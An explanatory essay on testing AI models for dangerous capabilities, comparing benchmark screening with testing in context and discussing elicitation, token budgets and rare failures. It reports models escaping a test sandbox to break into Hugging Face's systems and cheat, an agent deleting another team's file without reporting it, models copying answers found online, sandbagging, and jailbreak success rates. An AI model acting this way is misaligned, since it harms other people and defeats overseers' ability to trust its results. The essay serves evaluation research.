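# Testing AI models for dangerous capabilities before release: benchmark screening and testing in context

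## What is tested before an AI model is released, and in what two ways?

Before an AI developer releases a new model, its staff, and sometimes outside specialists, test the model for dangerous capabilities, which are abilities that could help someone cause serious harm. Examples include guiding a person through making a biological weapon and breaking into computer systems. The results help the developer decide whether to release the model, to whom, and with what safeguards.

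Most pre-release testing for dangerous capabilities relies on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with fixed scoring rules that testers apply in the same way to every model. Benchmarks are quick to run, so developers use them to screen for models that need closer testing or stronger safeguards. The alternative is testing in context, where testers observe the model, often for days or weeks, with the users, tools, data and supervision of a particular deployment, or in a close copy of it. A hospital's records assistant and a bank's coding agent may run on the same model and so share a benchmark score, but the model may not be equally safe in both places.

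### The model and the system around it

People rarely use a model on its own. Developers wrap it in a scaffold, software that gives the model tools, memory and the ability to act over many steps. They also add written instructions and often classifiers, which detect risky requests and block or divert them. These additions all affect test results. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a primer from a Washington research institute, notes that performance varies substantially with prompts, tools, scaffolds, time and the user's skill.

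Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has released one model under two names, Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1. According to the review *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, the only difference is that Fable has added classifiers. Classifiers made a large difference in the previous generation. Anthropic found that Mythos 5 scored far higher than an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, on tests of skills such as writing exploits (programs that take advantage of a software flaw). Fable 5 performed about as well as Opus 4.8 because its classifiers detected cyber requests and sent them to Opus 4.8 to answer.

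Outside testers then had to decide whether to score Fable 5 alone or the whole system, a difficulty DeepLearning.AI described in *Claude's Benchmark Problems*. Most evaluators used Fable 5 through its programming interface, where a flagged prompt produced a refusal. They could count that as a failure or let Opus 4.8 retry the prompt. In Anthropic's own apps the switch to Opus 4.8 happened automatically, and the company's coding tool recorded it in a separate log entry, so a tester who didn't check the logs would credit Fable 5 with another model's answers. Either choice is defensible, because a score for Fable 5 alone better indicates what someone could do after bypassing the filters, while a score for the whole system is closer to what an ordinary customer will experience.

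The system can also change while the model's name stays the same. *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER*, by the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, reports that scores on its biology refusal test change from day to day. SecureBio takes this as evidence that developers are adjusting the safeguards around their models.

### Capability and propensity

A capability is something a model is able to do, such as writing a working exploit, while a propensity is how it tends to behave, such as cheating on a task it could have done honestly. CSIS points out that dangerous capabilities and bad behavior can occur separately. For example, a perfectly obedient model may help a malicious user do harm, and a model may break rules in a misguided effort to be helpful without being dangerous.

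Capability and propensity can also combine. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models in an internal cybersecurity test had escaped their isolated environment and broken into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, where they obtained information that helped them cheat on the test. The models needed capability to find and use a previously unknown vulnerability, and using it to cheat reflected their propensity.

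Testers measure capability and propensity differently. To measure capability, they try to draw out the model's best performance with good prompts, suitable tools and repeated attempts, a process called elicitation. To measure propensity, they let the model work on a task without intervening and count how often it misbehaves. A refusal is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks a capability, since the model may be able to provide the information it withholds.

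### Thresholds and the safeguards they trigger

Toby Shevlane and colleagues made the general case for testing AI models for dangerous capabilities in *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (2023), and by 2024 Mary Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind had built an early suite of tests. In the talk *Dangerous Capability Evals* (2024), Phuong described the suite's four parts: hacking puzzles, attempts to persuade human volunteers, tasks an AI would need to master to keep copies of itself running, and tests of whether a model could reason about its own guardrails.

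DeepMind designed these tests to trigger some time before a capability became critical, and promised to restrict deployment or tighten security once a test triggered. Most of the practice still relies on this kind of commitment. A capability threshold is a level of dangerous capability at which a developer has said it will apply stronger safeguards or withhold release.

The margin matters because a test can easily understate a model's capabilities. Phuong reported that a few weeks of deliberate elicitation had raised scores by roughly another 30 per cent. A developer that set its warning threshold exactly at the dangerous level, and did not test thoroughly, could pass that level without noticing. Phuong also conceded that the tests of the time were too easy to justify drastic action, and that their link to the threats they represented was "very rough".

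Current practice is more specific, though it still involves a good deal of judgement. Developers publish thresholds for dangerous capabilities, and the safeguards attached to them, in documents they call safety frameworks. Anthropic has one threshold, CB-1, for help with known chemical and biological weapons and a higher one, CB-2, for help with novel ones. It treated Mythos 5 as having reached CB-1 and judged that the model had not crossed CB-2, but said the CB-2 judgement was much less clear than for earlier models. It also thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could give significant uplift to well-resourced attackers. Uplift is how much better people do at a task with a model's help than with ordinary resources such as the internet.

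### A standard test: the Frontier Hazard Tracker

The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, run by the AI safety firm Gray Swan, is a good example of current standardised testing. The firm's researchers write the benchmarks, test each new model release on them and publish the results. The tracker holds 17 benchmarks and reports on 78 models. Gray Swan keeps the test items private so that they stay out of training data.

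Two of the benchmarks concern chemical and biological weapons. Testers send the model jailbreaks, which are prompts that try to get past its safeguards, either in a single message or over a conversation. The score is the chance that one attempt succeeds. For GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November 2026, Gray Swan reports 1.4 per cent for chemical weapons and 2.9 per cent for biological weapons. Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon, released the same week, scored 5.7 and 6.2 per cent. Attackers can try more than once, and if each attempt independently had a 1.4 per cent chance, fifty attempts would give about an even chance of at least one success.

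A third benchmark tests for reward hacking, in which an agent games the measure of success instead of doing the job. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes 25 scenarios across 11 software environments, with five repeats of each variant. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in a storage area that several teams shared. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting what it had done. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 per cent of runs, Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1 per cent and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8 per cent. The margins of error are wide, with a range of 1.2 to 7.8 per cent for Claude Opus 5.5, which also scored 4.1 per cent. The order of the leading models is therefore uncertain, though the gap between the top and bottom models is not.

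The weapons benchmarks measure how well safeguards hold, and the cheating benchmark measures a model's tendency to cheat, so none of these three numbers measures a dangerous capability in the strict sense. A model with an expert's knowledge of pathogens can get an excellent score on a weapons benchmark if it reliably withholds that knowledge.

Gray Swan tests models as they come out, while other testers get access before release. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* describes testing an OpenAI model before launch with BioTIER, a set of harmless, ambiguous and high-risk biology prompts. GPT-5.6 Sol refused 66 per cent of the high-risk prompts, whereas the best models refuse more than 90 per cent. It responded correctly to 99 per cent of the safe prompts, which matters because a model that refused everything would look perfectly safe but be useless to a biology student.

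### A test in context: running a shop

*Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues, 2026) surveys several experiments, including Project Vend, in which Anthropic and its partner Andon Labs put Claude in charge of a small office shop for weeks. The shop had real customers, stock and money, and people monitored it. By the second phase it was making a weekly profit, but customers had also manipulated Claude into giving away stock. The customers looked for this weakness themselves, so nobody had to design a test for it in advance.

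Pilot use comes closer to a release decision. A limited group, often the developer's own staff, works with a model before everyone else does. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* describes the safeguards for internal use of GPT-6 Astra, a predecessor of the model on Gray Swan's tracker. The model first had to pass an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as its developers intend. OpenAI also monitored its full trajectories, the complete record of its reasoning and actions, which provided evidence about how the model behaved during ordinary work.

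### Five levels between the extremes

Kapoor and colleagues divide the range of tests between a quiz and a shop into five levels. At each more realistic level, the tester has less control.

The simplest tests use single questions, such as those in GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Testers can give every model hundreds of these questions, mark the answers against a key and compare the results exactly. But such tests miss nearly everything a model does apart from answering. Kapoor and colleagues give the example of a model that always guesses, which raises its accuracy on multiple-choice medical questions but makes it worse at supporting clinical decisions.

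The next level, open-ended chat, uses the kinds of requests real users type. The model has to work out what the person wants and compose a reply, which is much closer to ordinary use. But there is no longer an answer key, so a person or another model has to judge the reply, and judges don't always agree.

At the third level, the model works as an agent, using tools to complete a task, and testers score only the outcome. In SWE-bench, for instance, the model tries to fix real bugs in open-source software, and a fix counts if the code then passes a set of automated tests. Testers learn whether the model can act on its knowledge, but this kind of testing also adds new sources of error. An agent may fail because a website shows it a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep out bots, or it may succeed with work that no professional would accept. Kapoor and colleagues cite a study in which the software's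 maintainers would have rejected many of the fixes that passed the tests.

The fourth level keeps such tasks and adds log analysis, which examines the steps the agent took. Reviewers at NIST, the US standards agency, examined runs on Cybench, a set of 40 hacking tasks. They found three cases in which OpenAI's GPT-5 had solved a task with an answer it found online, and one in which the older o3 had done so. Scoring only the outcomes would have counted all four as successes. Because logs are long, testers increasingly use software to read them. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, uses an automatic monitor to look for cheating and treats its counts as lower bounds, because the monitor may miss some instances. Log analysis explains a score, but it takes more work and leaves an incomplete record, and the setting is usually still artificial.

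Open-world evaluations are the fifth level. Testers give an agent one or a few long, real tasks, such as publishing an app in Apple's store. They may step in when something irrelevant to the test blocks the agent, and they judge the result mainly from the logs. This is the best way to learn what an agent can do under favourable conditions, which may be what many users can do a year later. The method has serious drawbacks, which Kapoor and colleagues list. Other groups can hardly repeat the run. Two runs of the same agent can differ more than two different agents do, so the results can't be used to rank models. One success shows that an agent can do a task but not how often it would succeed, and human help makes it unclear who did the work.

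The boundaries are loose, and a benchmark's place on the scale can depend on how it is graded. OpenAI designed GDPval, a benchmark of long professional tasks, for expert human graders, which puts it near the top of the scale. But many published results come from a version graded by a language model, and that version is much more like an outcome-only benchmark.

The top level is also different from testing in context, because a test can be realistic without resembling a particular deployment. An agent that gets an app past Apple's reviewers has worked in the real world, but a hospital would learn rather little from that about how the agent will treat patient records.

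### Two kinds of validity

A score that looks sound can mislead if it lacks construct validity, the degree to which a test measures what it claims to measure, or external validity, the degree to which a result holds outside the conditions of the test. The 0.8 per cent figure for reward hacking would lack construct validity as a measure of honesty if GPT-6.2 Astra had merely learned to recognise the sort of loophole that test-writers like to plant. It would lack external validity if it did capture honesty in those 11 environments, but the model cut corners in a company's billing system under deadline.

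Kapoor and colleagues focus mainly on construct validity, and argue that benchmark scores can be too high or too low. Developers can train towards any task precise enough for a benchmark, which inflates scores. Incidental obstacles and small budgets lower them. Readers therefore cannot tell from the score alone whether a screening result is too alarming or too reassuring.

Companies and journalists still use screening scores as forecasts. The title of Cawley (2026), *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, is itself a forecast that evidence could support or contradict. How well do screening scores predict what a model will do in a particular deployment? What does testing in context find that screening misses, and is that worth the expense and the risk to the people involved? When the two kinds of evidence conflict, which should a developer base the release decision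 on?

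## Can a model be dangerous apart from the setting in which it is used?

A screening score can forecast what happens in a deployment only if some of the danger comes from the model itself, whatever the setting. In *AI safety is not a model property* (2024), an essay for their newsletter, now called AI as Normal Technology, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that very little of it does. If they are right, most context-free screening is meant to answer a question that has no answer unless the setting is specified.

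### The argument against model-level safety

Narayanan and Kapoor start from the claim that the harm an output does depends on who uses it and for what. For example, they cite research that found true but misleading social media posts increased vaccine hesitancy about 50 times as much as false ones. Someone running a disinformation campaign can therefore ask a model for the same accurate summaries of real news stories that a student might ask for, and add the misleading context afterwards.

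The model has no access to the facts that distinguish the campaigner from the student, because users choose what to put in a prompt and people with bad intentions leave those intentions out. Narayanan and Kapoor think jailbreaks may be fixable, but this problem is more basic because the campaigner never needs to get past a safeguard.

They conclude that, with few exceptions, nobody can tell whether a model is safe by examining the model alone. A developer who tries will let some harmful uses through and refuse some innocent ones. Most defences against misuse therefore belong outside the model, where attackers use its outputs.

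Their main exception is sexual imagery of children, which is harmful whatever anyone does with it. They originally also listed intimate images made without the subject's consent, but withdrew that example in a footnote after a reader pointed out that a model can't detect whether the subject consented. They still think it worthwhile for developers to block all nude images, whereas a model that refused to write any emails would be hard to justify. The correction matters to the argument because it means that a model-level rule can work without context, provided that innocent users lose little by it.

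The essay is mainly about misuse, and Narayanan and Kapoor think their argument applies less strongly to accidents and reward hacking. They would keep red teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses, to give early warning of what attackers will soon be able to do. They would prefer outsiders to do it, because a developer that builds the best hacking tools it can may discover a danger it cannot fix.

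### Which step the replies deny

Cullen O'Keefe, director of research at the Institute for Law & AI, answered them in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property* (2024). He argues that some safety measures make sense for the model and others for the system or the deployment, and that it is unhelpful to rule out either kind entirely.

O'Keefe can accept that harm depends on use and that a model often lacks the relevant facts, but he denies that the conclusion follows. A lock on a hospital's drugs cabinet keeps out patients as well as thieves, and hospitals still lock the cabinet. The two sides are closer than their titles suggest. Narayanan and Kapoor allow exceptions, and O'Keefe agrees that many measures belong outside the model, so they mainly disagree about how many dangers are exceptions.

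Some readers went further in their comments on the essay, which appeared in the newsletter then called AI Snake Oil. One asked what happens if a model does something malicious that no user requested. Another objected that "not enough to ensure safety" is a different claim from "cannot pose a safety issue". Both objections look stronger after the Hugging Face break-in, in which no user had a malicious purpose to conceal from OpenAI's models.

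That incident still depended partly on the setting. *AI Safety* (2026) distinguishes model-level failures (patterns in how a model interprets and pursues a goal) from system-level failures (weaknesses in the scaffold, permissions or oversight around it). OpenAI's models already had a tendency to cheat, but they also needed a way out of their test environment.

### Upstream and downstream safety

Safety engineers have long faced a similar problem with machines and their parts. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) distinguishes upstream safety, which concerns the general model, from downstream safety, which concerns a complete system where it is used. Upstream questions include whether a model could help someone make a bioweapon or could evade human control. Downstream work on a self-driving car would consider the road layouts, speed limits and weather it is meant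 to handle.

Downstream engineers begin with a hazard, a situation that could lead to harm, such as a syringe pump delivering the wrong dose. They work back to the faults that could cause it and add controls. They then write a safety case, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for a specific application in a defined environment. By that definition, they cannot write a safety case for a system without specifying its application and environment.

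McDermid and colleagues illustrate the point with a humanoid robot. In a care home it may touch frail people who move unpredictably, so engineers would limit the force it can apply. In a factory the people most at risk are likely to be maintenance workers, and the most important control may be a way to switch off the robot's autonomy before they approach.

The car industry has a procedure for analysing a part before anyone knows which vehicle it will go into, but McDermid and colleagues report that it is difficult in practice. One of them advised on a flat electric motor that might drive each wheel separately, drive only the rear wheels, or combine one motor on the rear axle with one at each front wheel. Analysing all the possible arrangements was more complex than analysing one actual design. Nobody can even list all the uses of a general-purpose model, whereas a motor has only a handful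 of arrangements.

McDermid and colleagues still see a role for upstream testing. They compare the capabilities in developers' safety frameworks to a bursting jet engine, which can cut power, hydraulic and fuel lines at once. Aircraft engineers analyse such events separately because the consequences spread so far. Downstream engineers could also learn from upstream tests how a model tends to fail. If a model does badly in conditions unlike its training, the engineers of a self-driving car can check whether German road signs differ from French ones in ways that matter. How to pass on this information is still a research problem.

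The two traditions also accept very different failure rates. Downstream targets can be as low as one failure in a million operations or hours of use, while upstream testers were reporting jailbreak success rates in the tens of per cent. The best rates on Gray Swan's tracker are now much lower, but 1.4 per cent is still 14,000 times one in a million. This comparison also needs context, because the jailbreak rates measure deliberate attacks, while the downstream targets cover ordinary operation.

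### Moving evaluation towards real use

For *Under the radar?* (2024), researchers at Britain's Ada Lovelace Institute interviewed 16 experts from AI developers, testing companies, universities and civil society. Many said they could not design a safety test without knowing the model's purpose, and some thought tests that ignored the use case made no sense. One recommended following aviation, where regulators define safety separately for each category of aircraft.

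The interviewees disagreed about whether better research could fix this. Some, including people in industry, doubted that anyone would define meaningful tests and risk thresholds outside a very specific use. Others thought it difficult but achievable. The Ada Lovelace Institute concluded that laboratory tests and model-level safeguards are valuable but must be paired with tests in context. Sixteen interviews from early 2024 are good evidence of professional opinion, but they cannot show how often context changes a test's result.

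Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025), in *Safe for Whom?*, measured how the safety of health and financial advice depends on who receives it. They collected answers from GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and had another model rate each answer's safety on a seven-point scale, first for a generic user and then for a particular person described in a profile. People with professional experience in healthcare or finance wrote the profiles. The same answers scored 5, or safe, for the generic user but 3, or somewhat unsafe, for highly vulnerable people.

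When Kempermann and colleagues added up to five personal details to the prompts, as users might do to explain their circumstances, the gap shrank but did not disappear. They did not check the ratings against human experts on a large scale, so the direction of the effect is more reliable than its size. The study concerns ordinary advice rather than weapons, but it extends the argument about context to an area where Narayanan and Kapoor thought it made sense to study models on their own.

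*Reality Check* (Schwartz, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025) proposes a new evaluation system built around such differences. It separates first-order effects, such as whether an answer is accurate or toxic, from second-order effects, which are the longer-term results of people using AI. Benchmarks measure first-order effects. For example, a benchmark can show whether a summary is accurate, but not whether an office that relies on such summaries starts making worse decisions.

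In their proposal, the people a system will affect first help define the problem and what counts as success. Red teamers then look for failures, and field tests show how often those failures occur in regular use. In a field test, hundreds or thousands of people would use a system over days or weeks in a protected environment, and researchers would study both what people did and what the system produced. Shared testing hubs would bring together experts from universities, companies and civil society.

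Schwartz and colleagues propose a programme but have no results from it yet. They acknowledge that the infrastructure does not exist, that many people see contextual work as slow and expensive, and that feedback from thousands of users would not automatically reveal effects on a whole society. They make a strong case that benchmarks leave out human behaviour, but they do not settle whether field tests would improve release decisions.

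### Why developers test the general model anyway

A developer cannot field-test every use of its model, because it does not know what most of those uses will be. Hundreds of applications may depend on one model, and a single flaw can affect them all. *Report on NSF Workshop on Science of Safe AI* (2025) compares one bad driver with a fleet of autonomous vehicles that all make the same unsafe choice.

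The companies that build those applications cannot always fill the gap. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) points out that they often rely on another company's model, which may change outside their control. A hospital could spend months testing a records assistant and then find that the supplier had updated the underlying model.

Testing before release matters most when a developer publishes a model's weights, the learned numbers that make it work, because the developer has no later chance to act. Anyone can copy the model, and the developer cannot recall it. Users can also retrain it, which can easily remove its safety training. Narayanan and Kapoor favour monitoring how people use a model and catching misuse afterwards, but a developer can't monitor copies running on other people's computers.

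Narayanan and Kapoor would ask how much risk the release adds to what existing models and other technologies allow. In 2024 they and their collaborators judged that open models added little risk from automated detection of software vulnerabilities, but substantial risk from intimate images made without consent. The judgement about software predates the Hugging Face break-in. The question is still a good one, but it has to be answered again for each new generation of models.

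### A pathogen and an email

The microbiologist David Relman tested a chatbot and was alarmed by its advice on a pathogen. According to Futurism's *Bug Tester*, the chatbot suggested how to modify the pathogen to cause more deaths and resist known treatments, and how a user could avoid getting caught. Relman would not name the pathogen or the company. Hardly anyone has a legitimate need for such advice, and no hospital, school or bank would want its assistant to provide it. A developer can therefore block it everywhere with little effect on innocent users.

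Narayanan and Kapoor would object that the information is already on the internet, and that the hard parts are obtaining materials, growing the pathogen and spreading it. Anthropic made a similar point in response to concerns like Relman's, saying that plausible text is very different from what someone would need to act. These objections are a good reason not to treat one frightening conversation as proof of danger. But how much a model helps has to be measured, and the answer can change, as Anthropic's own judgement of Mythos 5 suggests.

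Context matters much more for routine questions about growing cells, which a student and a terrorist might both ask. It matters most for something like a persuasive email. A payroll office might send a message every month that warns an employee of a deadline and asks her to open an attached form. A thief could send the same words with malicious software attached, and the model that wrote them would have no access to the attachment. A tester could measure how persuasive the email is, but the score would be the same for both senders. Email scanners and lists of blocked web addresses are better defences because they target the attachment or link that does the damage.

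If an agent carries out the whole attack, from researching the victim to taking over the account and hiding the evidence, the malicious steps are part of the agent's own work, so a tester can check whether it can complete them. An attacker might still divide the job into innocent-looking pieces.

### What a model-level test can address

An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute distinguishes hazards, which are possibilities of harm, from the harms that occur. In those terms, a model can be a hazard on its own, but it needs a setting to do harm. Testing a general model is most useful when it shows that a hazard is absent. If a model can't help design a pathogen even with good tools and expert prompting, it can't do so in a hospital or a bank either, so the tester doesn't need to know which of them will use it. Safety researchers call this an inability argument. Finding a hazard is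 less informative, because it shows that harm is possible somewhere but not where.

An argument that a model lacks a dangerous capability covers only the system the testers had in mind. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) examines Google DeepMind's argument that a model was unable to scheme, or secretly pursue goals of its own. The reviewers could not tell whether "model" meant the language model alone or also its scaffold, memory, tools and guardrails. DeepMind had said the argument applied to internal deployment, but did not fully describe which teams would use the model, for what purposes or under what oversight.

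Model-level tests can also address outputs that are harmful whoever receives them, and outputs that developers can block with little loss to anyone else. They can give partial evidence about a model's tendency to cheat or deceive, since the model carries that tendency into every deployment, though the damage depends on what each deployment allows it to do. They cannot determine whether a persuasive email is fraudulent or whether sound financial advice will ruin a particular customer, because the developer does not have the necessary facts about senders and customers when it tests the model.

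## What does passing or failing a screening test establish?

An inability argument is only as strong as its tests' record of catching models that have the capability. "Pass" and "fail" are confusing here, because a model that fails every task in a hacking test passes the safety screening. Saying that a test flags or clears a model is clearer.

### The arithmetic of a screen

Tests for dangerous capabilities can err in the same ways as medical screening, so testers can use the same terms. "Dangerous" here means only that a model has the capability in question. A false negative is a dangerous model that the test clears, and a false positive is a harmless model that it flags. Sensitivity is the share of dangerous models that the test flags, and specificity is the share of harmless models that it clears.

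In an invented example, testers screen 100 models, 10 of them dangerous, with a test that has a sensitivity of 90 per cent and a specificity of 80 per cent. The test flags 9 of the 10 dangerous models. It also flags 18 of the 90 harmless models, so a third of the 27 flagged models are dangerous. Of the 73 models that the test clears, 1 is dangerous, or about 1.4 per cent, compared with 10 per cent of all the models screened.

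These proportions depend on how many models were dangerous to begin with. If 50 of the 100 were dangerous, the same screen would miss 5 of them and clear 40 harmless models, so 11 per cent of the cleared models would be dangerous. A clean result on an unchanged test becomes less reassuring as models in general become more capable.

Suppose the testers then give the 27 flagged models a second, deeper test with a sensitivity of 90 per cent and a specificity of 95 per cent.

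| | Dangerous models (10) | Harmless models (90) |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged by the screen | 9 | 18 |
| Flagged by both tests | about 8 | about 1 |
| Cleared by one test or the other | about 2 | about 89 |

False alarms fall from 18 to about 1, which spares about 17 harmless models from unnecessary safeguards. But the second test also clears about 1 of the 9 dangerous models it receives, so the two tests together catch only about 8 of the 10. Even a perfect second test could catch only 9, because the first test missed the tenth.

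To miss fewer dangerous models, testers have to improve the screen or lower the score at which it flags a model. Lowering the score causes more false alarms, which developers may deliberately accept. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments*, a report on practice among leading AI developers, missing a harmful capability has worse consequences than running an unnecessary test. But developers can follow up on only a limited number of false alarms, because automated benchmarks take days, while closer testing can take a couple of weeks and trials with human volunteers need far more resources.

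Testers could instead give both tests to all 100 models and clear only those that neither test flags. If the tests made their mistakes independently, a dangerous model would pass both only 1 per cent of the time (10 per cent of 10 per cent). But if neither test gives the model internet access, any model that is dangerous only when it can search the web will pass both, and the second clean result will add nothing to the first. In the worst case the miss rate stays at 10 per cent, ten times the rate for independent tests. A shared flaw can also reduce the number of false alarms that the second test corrects. If both tests flag any model that knows textbook virology, the second test will clear far fewer than 17 of the 18 harmless models.

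In practice, testers rarely know a test's sensitivity. To measure it for a bioweapons benchmark, they would need many models they already knew were dangerous. The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that developers often do too little to check whether benchmarks measure what they are meant to measure. Testers can still look for reasons a capable model might score badly.

### From "did not" to "cannot"

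The most common reason is weak elicitation. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic work on AI capabilities, argues that a claim about a model's capabilities, made without saying how the testers drew them out, is "really just a claim about a testing configuration". Elicitation can make a very large difference to results. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026) cites results for Claude 3.5 Sonnet on SWE-Bench Verified, a version of SWE-bench, where the model fixed 33 per cent of the bugs with light elicitation and 62.2 per cent with heavy elicitation.

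Weak elicitation lowers the screen's sensitivity. If the screen in the invented example caught only half of the dangerous models, 5 of the 77 models it cleared would be dangerous, or 6.5 per cent instead of 1.4 per cent.

Much recent work concerns the budget, which is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) a model may process and produce before the testers stop it. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) gave six models much larger budgets than usual on five benchmarks. When a model ran short of working memory, the software replaced earlier steps with a summary. Models could submit up to 999 answers per task, and in half the runs they received a message saying whether each answer was right. The table shows the average rise in scores from the largest commonly used budget to the largest budget in the study.

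| Benchmark | Subject | Usual budget (tokens) | Raised budget (tokens) | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | expert knowledge | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath | advanced mathematics | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench | computer tasks | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | software engineering | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
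| HealthBench | medical conversations | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The gains varied widely between models, and the FrontierMath figure rests on only 12 problems. Scores on the two computing benchmarks rose little, partly because testers already run them with generous budgets. McFadyen and colleagues also credited a model with its best answer, even if it later replaced that answer with a worse one. This scoring is reasonable when the user is a hacker, who can see whether an exploit works, but too lenient when the user is a patient who can't tell good medical advice from bad.

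Among dangerous capabilities, token limits matter most in tests of hacking. UK AISI estimates the length of hacking task a model can complete 80 per cent of the time, measured by how long a human expert would need. In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, AISI limits models to 2.5 million tokens per task so that it can compare them over the years, and acknowledges that this understates what they can do. AISI's *More compute, more capability* found that raising the limit to 50 million tokens increases the estimate for the best models from about 2 hours to about 14.

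One of the institute's tests, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a company's network that would take an expert roughly 20 hours. No model completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens. A tester who stopped every run at 10 million would have seen no completed attacks and might have concluded that the models lacked the skill. UK AISI had earlier found that raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance on such simulations by up to 59 per cent, and that the person running the model needed no particular technical skill to get the improvement.

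Attackers can afford larger token budgets. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, written with the security company Irregular, the average run with a limit of 50 million tokens cost about $10, and the most expensive cost less than $60. About 8 per cent of the tasks were solved only when the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million. Testers pay more than an attacker because they must run many tasks several times each, and each doubling of the budget adds only about the same gain as the one before. But a developer that saves money by setting a lower limit may misjudge whether a model has reached a capability threshold. AISI gives the hypothetical case of a model that succeeds 5 per cent of the time with 2 million tokens and 30 per cent with 50 million.

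Even thorough testers can use only the tools available at the time, and the Frontier Model Forum warns that a model that fails a test with those tools may pass it with tools that appear after the model's release. An attacker could also combine two models, one good at ideas and the other at carrying them out, when neither looks dangerous alone. For these reasons, some developers add a safety margin to their results or treat them as valid only for a limited time. The model may also change between tests. AISI tested an early version of Anthropic's Mythos Preview and then a later one, which became the first to complete a simulated attack called Cooling Tower, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts.

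A model can also score low because it refuses to answer or deliberately does badly. Developers often test a version of the model that rarely refuses, so that refusals don't hide a capability. Deliberate underperformance, called sandbagging, is harder to deal with. A model might do it because it recognises that it is being tested. The Forum's undated report judged that models did not yet sandbag on their own initiative to a worrying extent. It mentions comparing a model's answers with each other and examining its reasoning as countermeasures. It also recommends treating an unexpectedly low score as a warning, since either sandbagging or a broken test could explain it.

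A low score is still evidence of limited ability, and it is much stronger evidence when the score has stopped rising as the token budget grows. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 levelled off at an early stage of The Last Ones, and McFadyen and colleagues think it had probably reached the limit of its ability. If its score had still been rising when the testers stopped, the result would have supported only a lower bound. AISI is trying to define minimum informative budgets by checking whether extra tokens still allow a model to solve harder tasks.

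A model's score can stop rising as the testing budget grows because of how the budget is used, even when the model is capable of more. All six models levelled off early on HealthBench when they worked through one long attempt. When McFadyen and colleagues split the same total budget among ten separate attempts and counted a task as solved if any attempt succeeded, the success rate rose from 50 to 78 per cent. So "this model cannot do it" usually means "skilled testers, using the methods they thought an attacker might use, could not get it to do it". That can be enough for a release decision if the testers tried hard and the score was far below the danger level.

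### Failures too rare to appear in a test

Even with better elicitation, some failures are too rare to show up in a test of ordinary size. A tester might send a model 1,000 prompts and find no harmful replies. If the model's true failure rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no harmful replies to *n* prompts is (1 − *p*)^*n*. For 1,000 prompts and a failure rate of 0.3 per cent, that chance is about 5 per cent. It would be even lower at a higher failure rate, so statisticians call 0.3 per cent the 95 per cent upper bound. In general, if *n* independent trials produce no failures, the upper bound is about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3.

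If the developer then releases the model and people hold 100 million conversations with it, a failure rate of 0.3 per cent means 300,000 failures. The clean test cannot rule out that many, though it does not make that many likely, and the true number could be zero. To bring the upper bound down to 100 failures, the tester would need to run 3 million prompts without a failure.

The rule also assumes that the trials are independent and resemble real use. A thousand rewordings of the same 20 questions are not a thousand independent trials. Sending each question only once can also miss harmful answers, because a model's output is partly random and the same question can get a refusal on one attempt and a harmful answer on another.

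In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) tested five small open models on 313 harmful questions. Llama-3.1-8B answered 1.6 per cent of the questions harmfully when they took only its most predictable reply, but gave at least one harmful answer to 74 per cent when they sampled 10,000 replies to each question. For Qwen2.5-7B, the figures were 1.6 and 63.9 per cent, so two models with the same score on a quick test can fail at different rates under repeated questioning.

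The result also depends on the specificity of the model that judged which replies were harmful. If it wrongly labelled just one harmless reply in 10,000 as harmful, those errors alone would produce a "harmful" answer to about 63 per cent of the questions. When the same judge assessed a third model, Olmo-3-7B, it labelled answers harmful for only 17.9 per cent of the questions, so such errors probably do not explain the whole result, though they could explain part of it.

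Small changes in wording also made a big difference. Angell and colleagues estimated that Llama-3.1-8B would give a harmful answer to one question about spreading xenophobic attitudes roughly once in 8 million tries, but would do so 28 per cent of the time for a paraphrase with no trick in it. A tester who happened to choose the first wording would almost certainly have missed the problem.

### Forecasting failures from a clean test

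Anthropic points out that a jailbreak may fail thousands of times in testing and still work after a million attempts in real use. Researchers there and elsewhere have tried to forecast such failures without running a million tests. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) observes that a clean result doesn't show how likely a prompt is to produce a harmful reply. If one prompt produces a harmful reply once in 10,000 tries and another once in a billion, both will almost certainly look safe when the tester sends each of them once.

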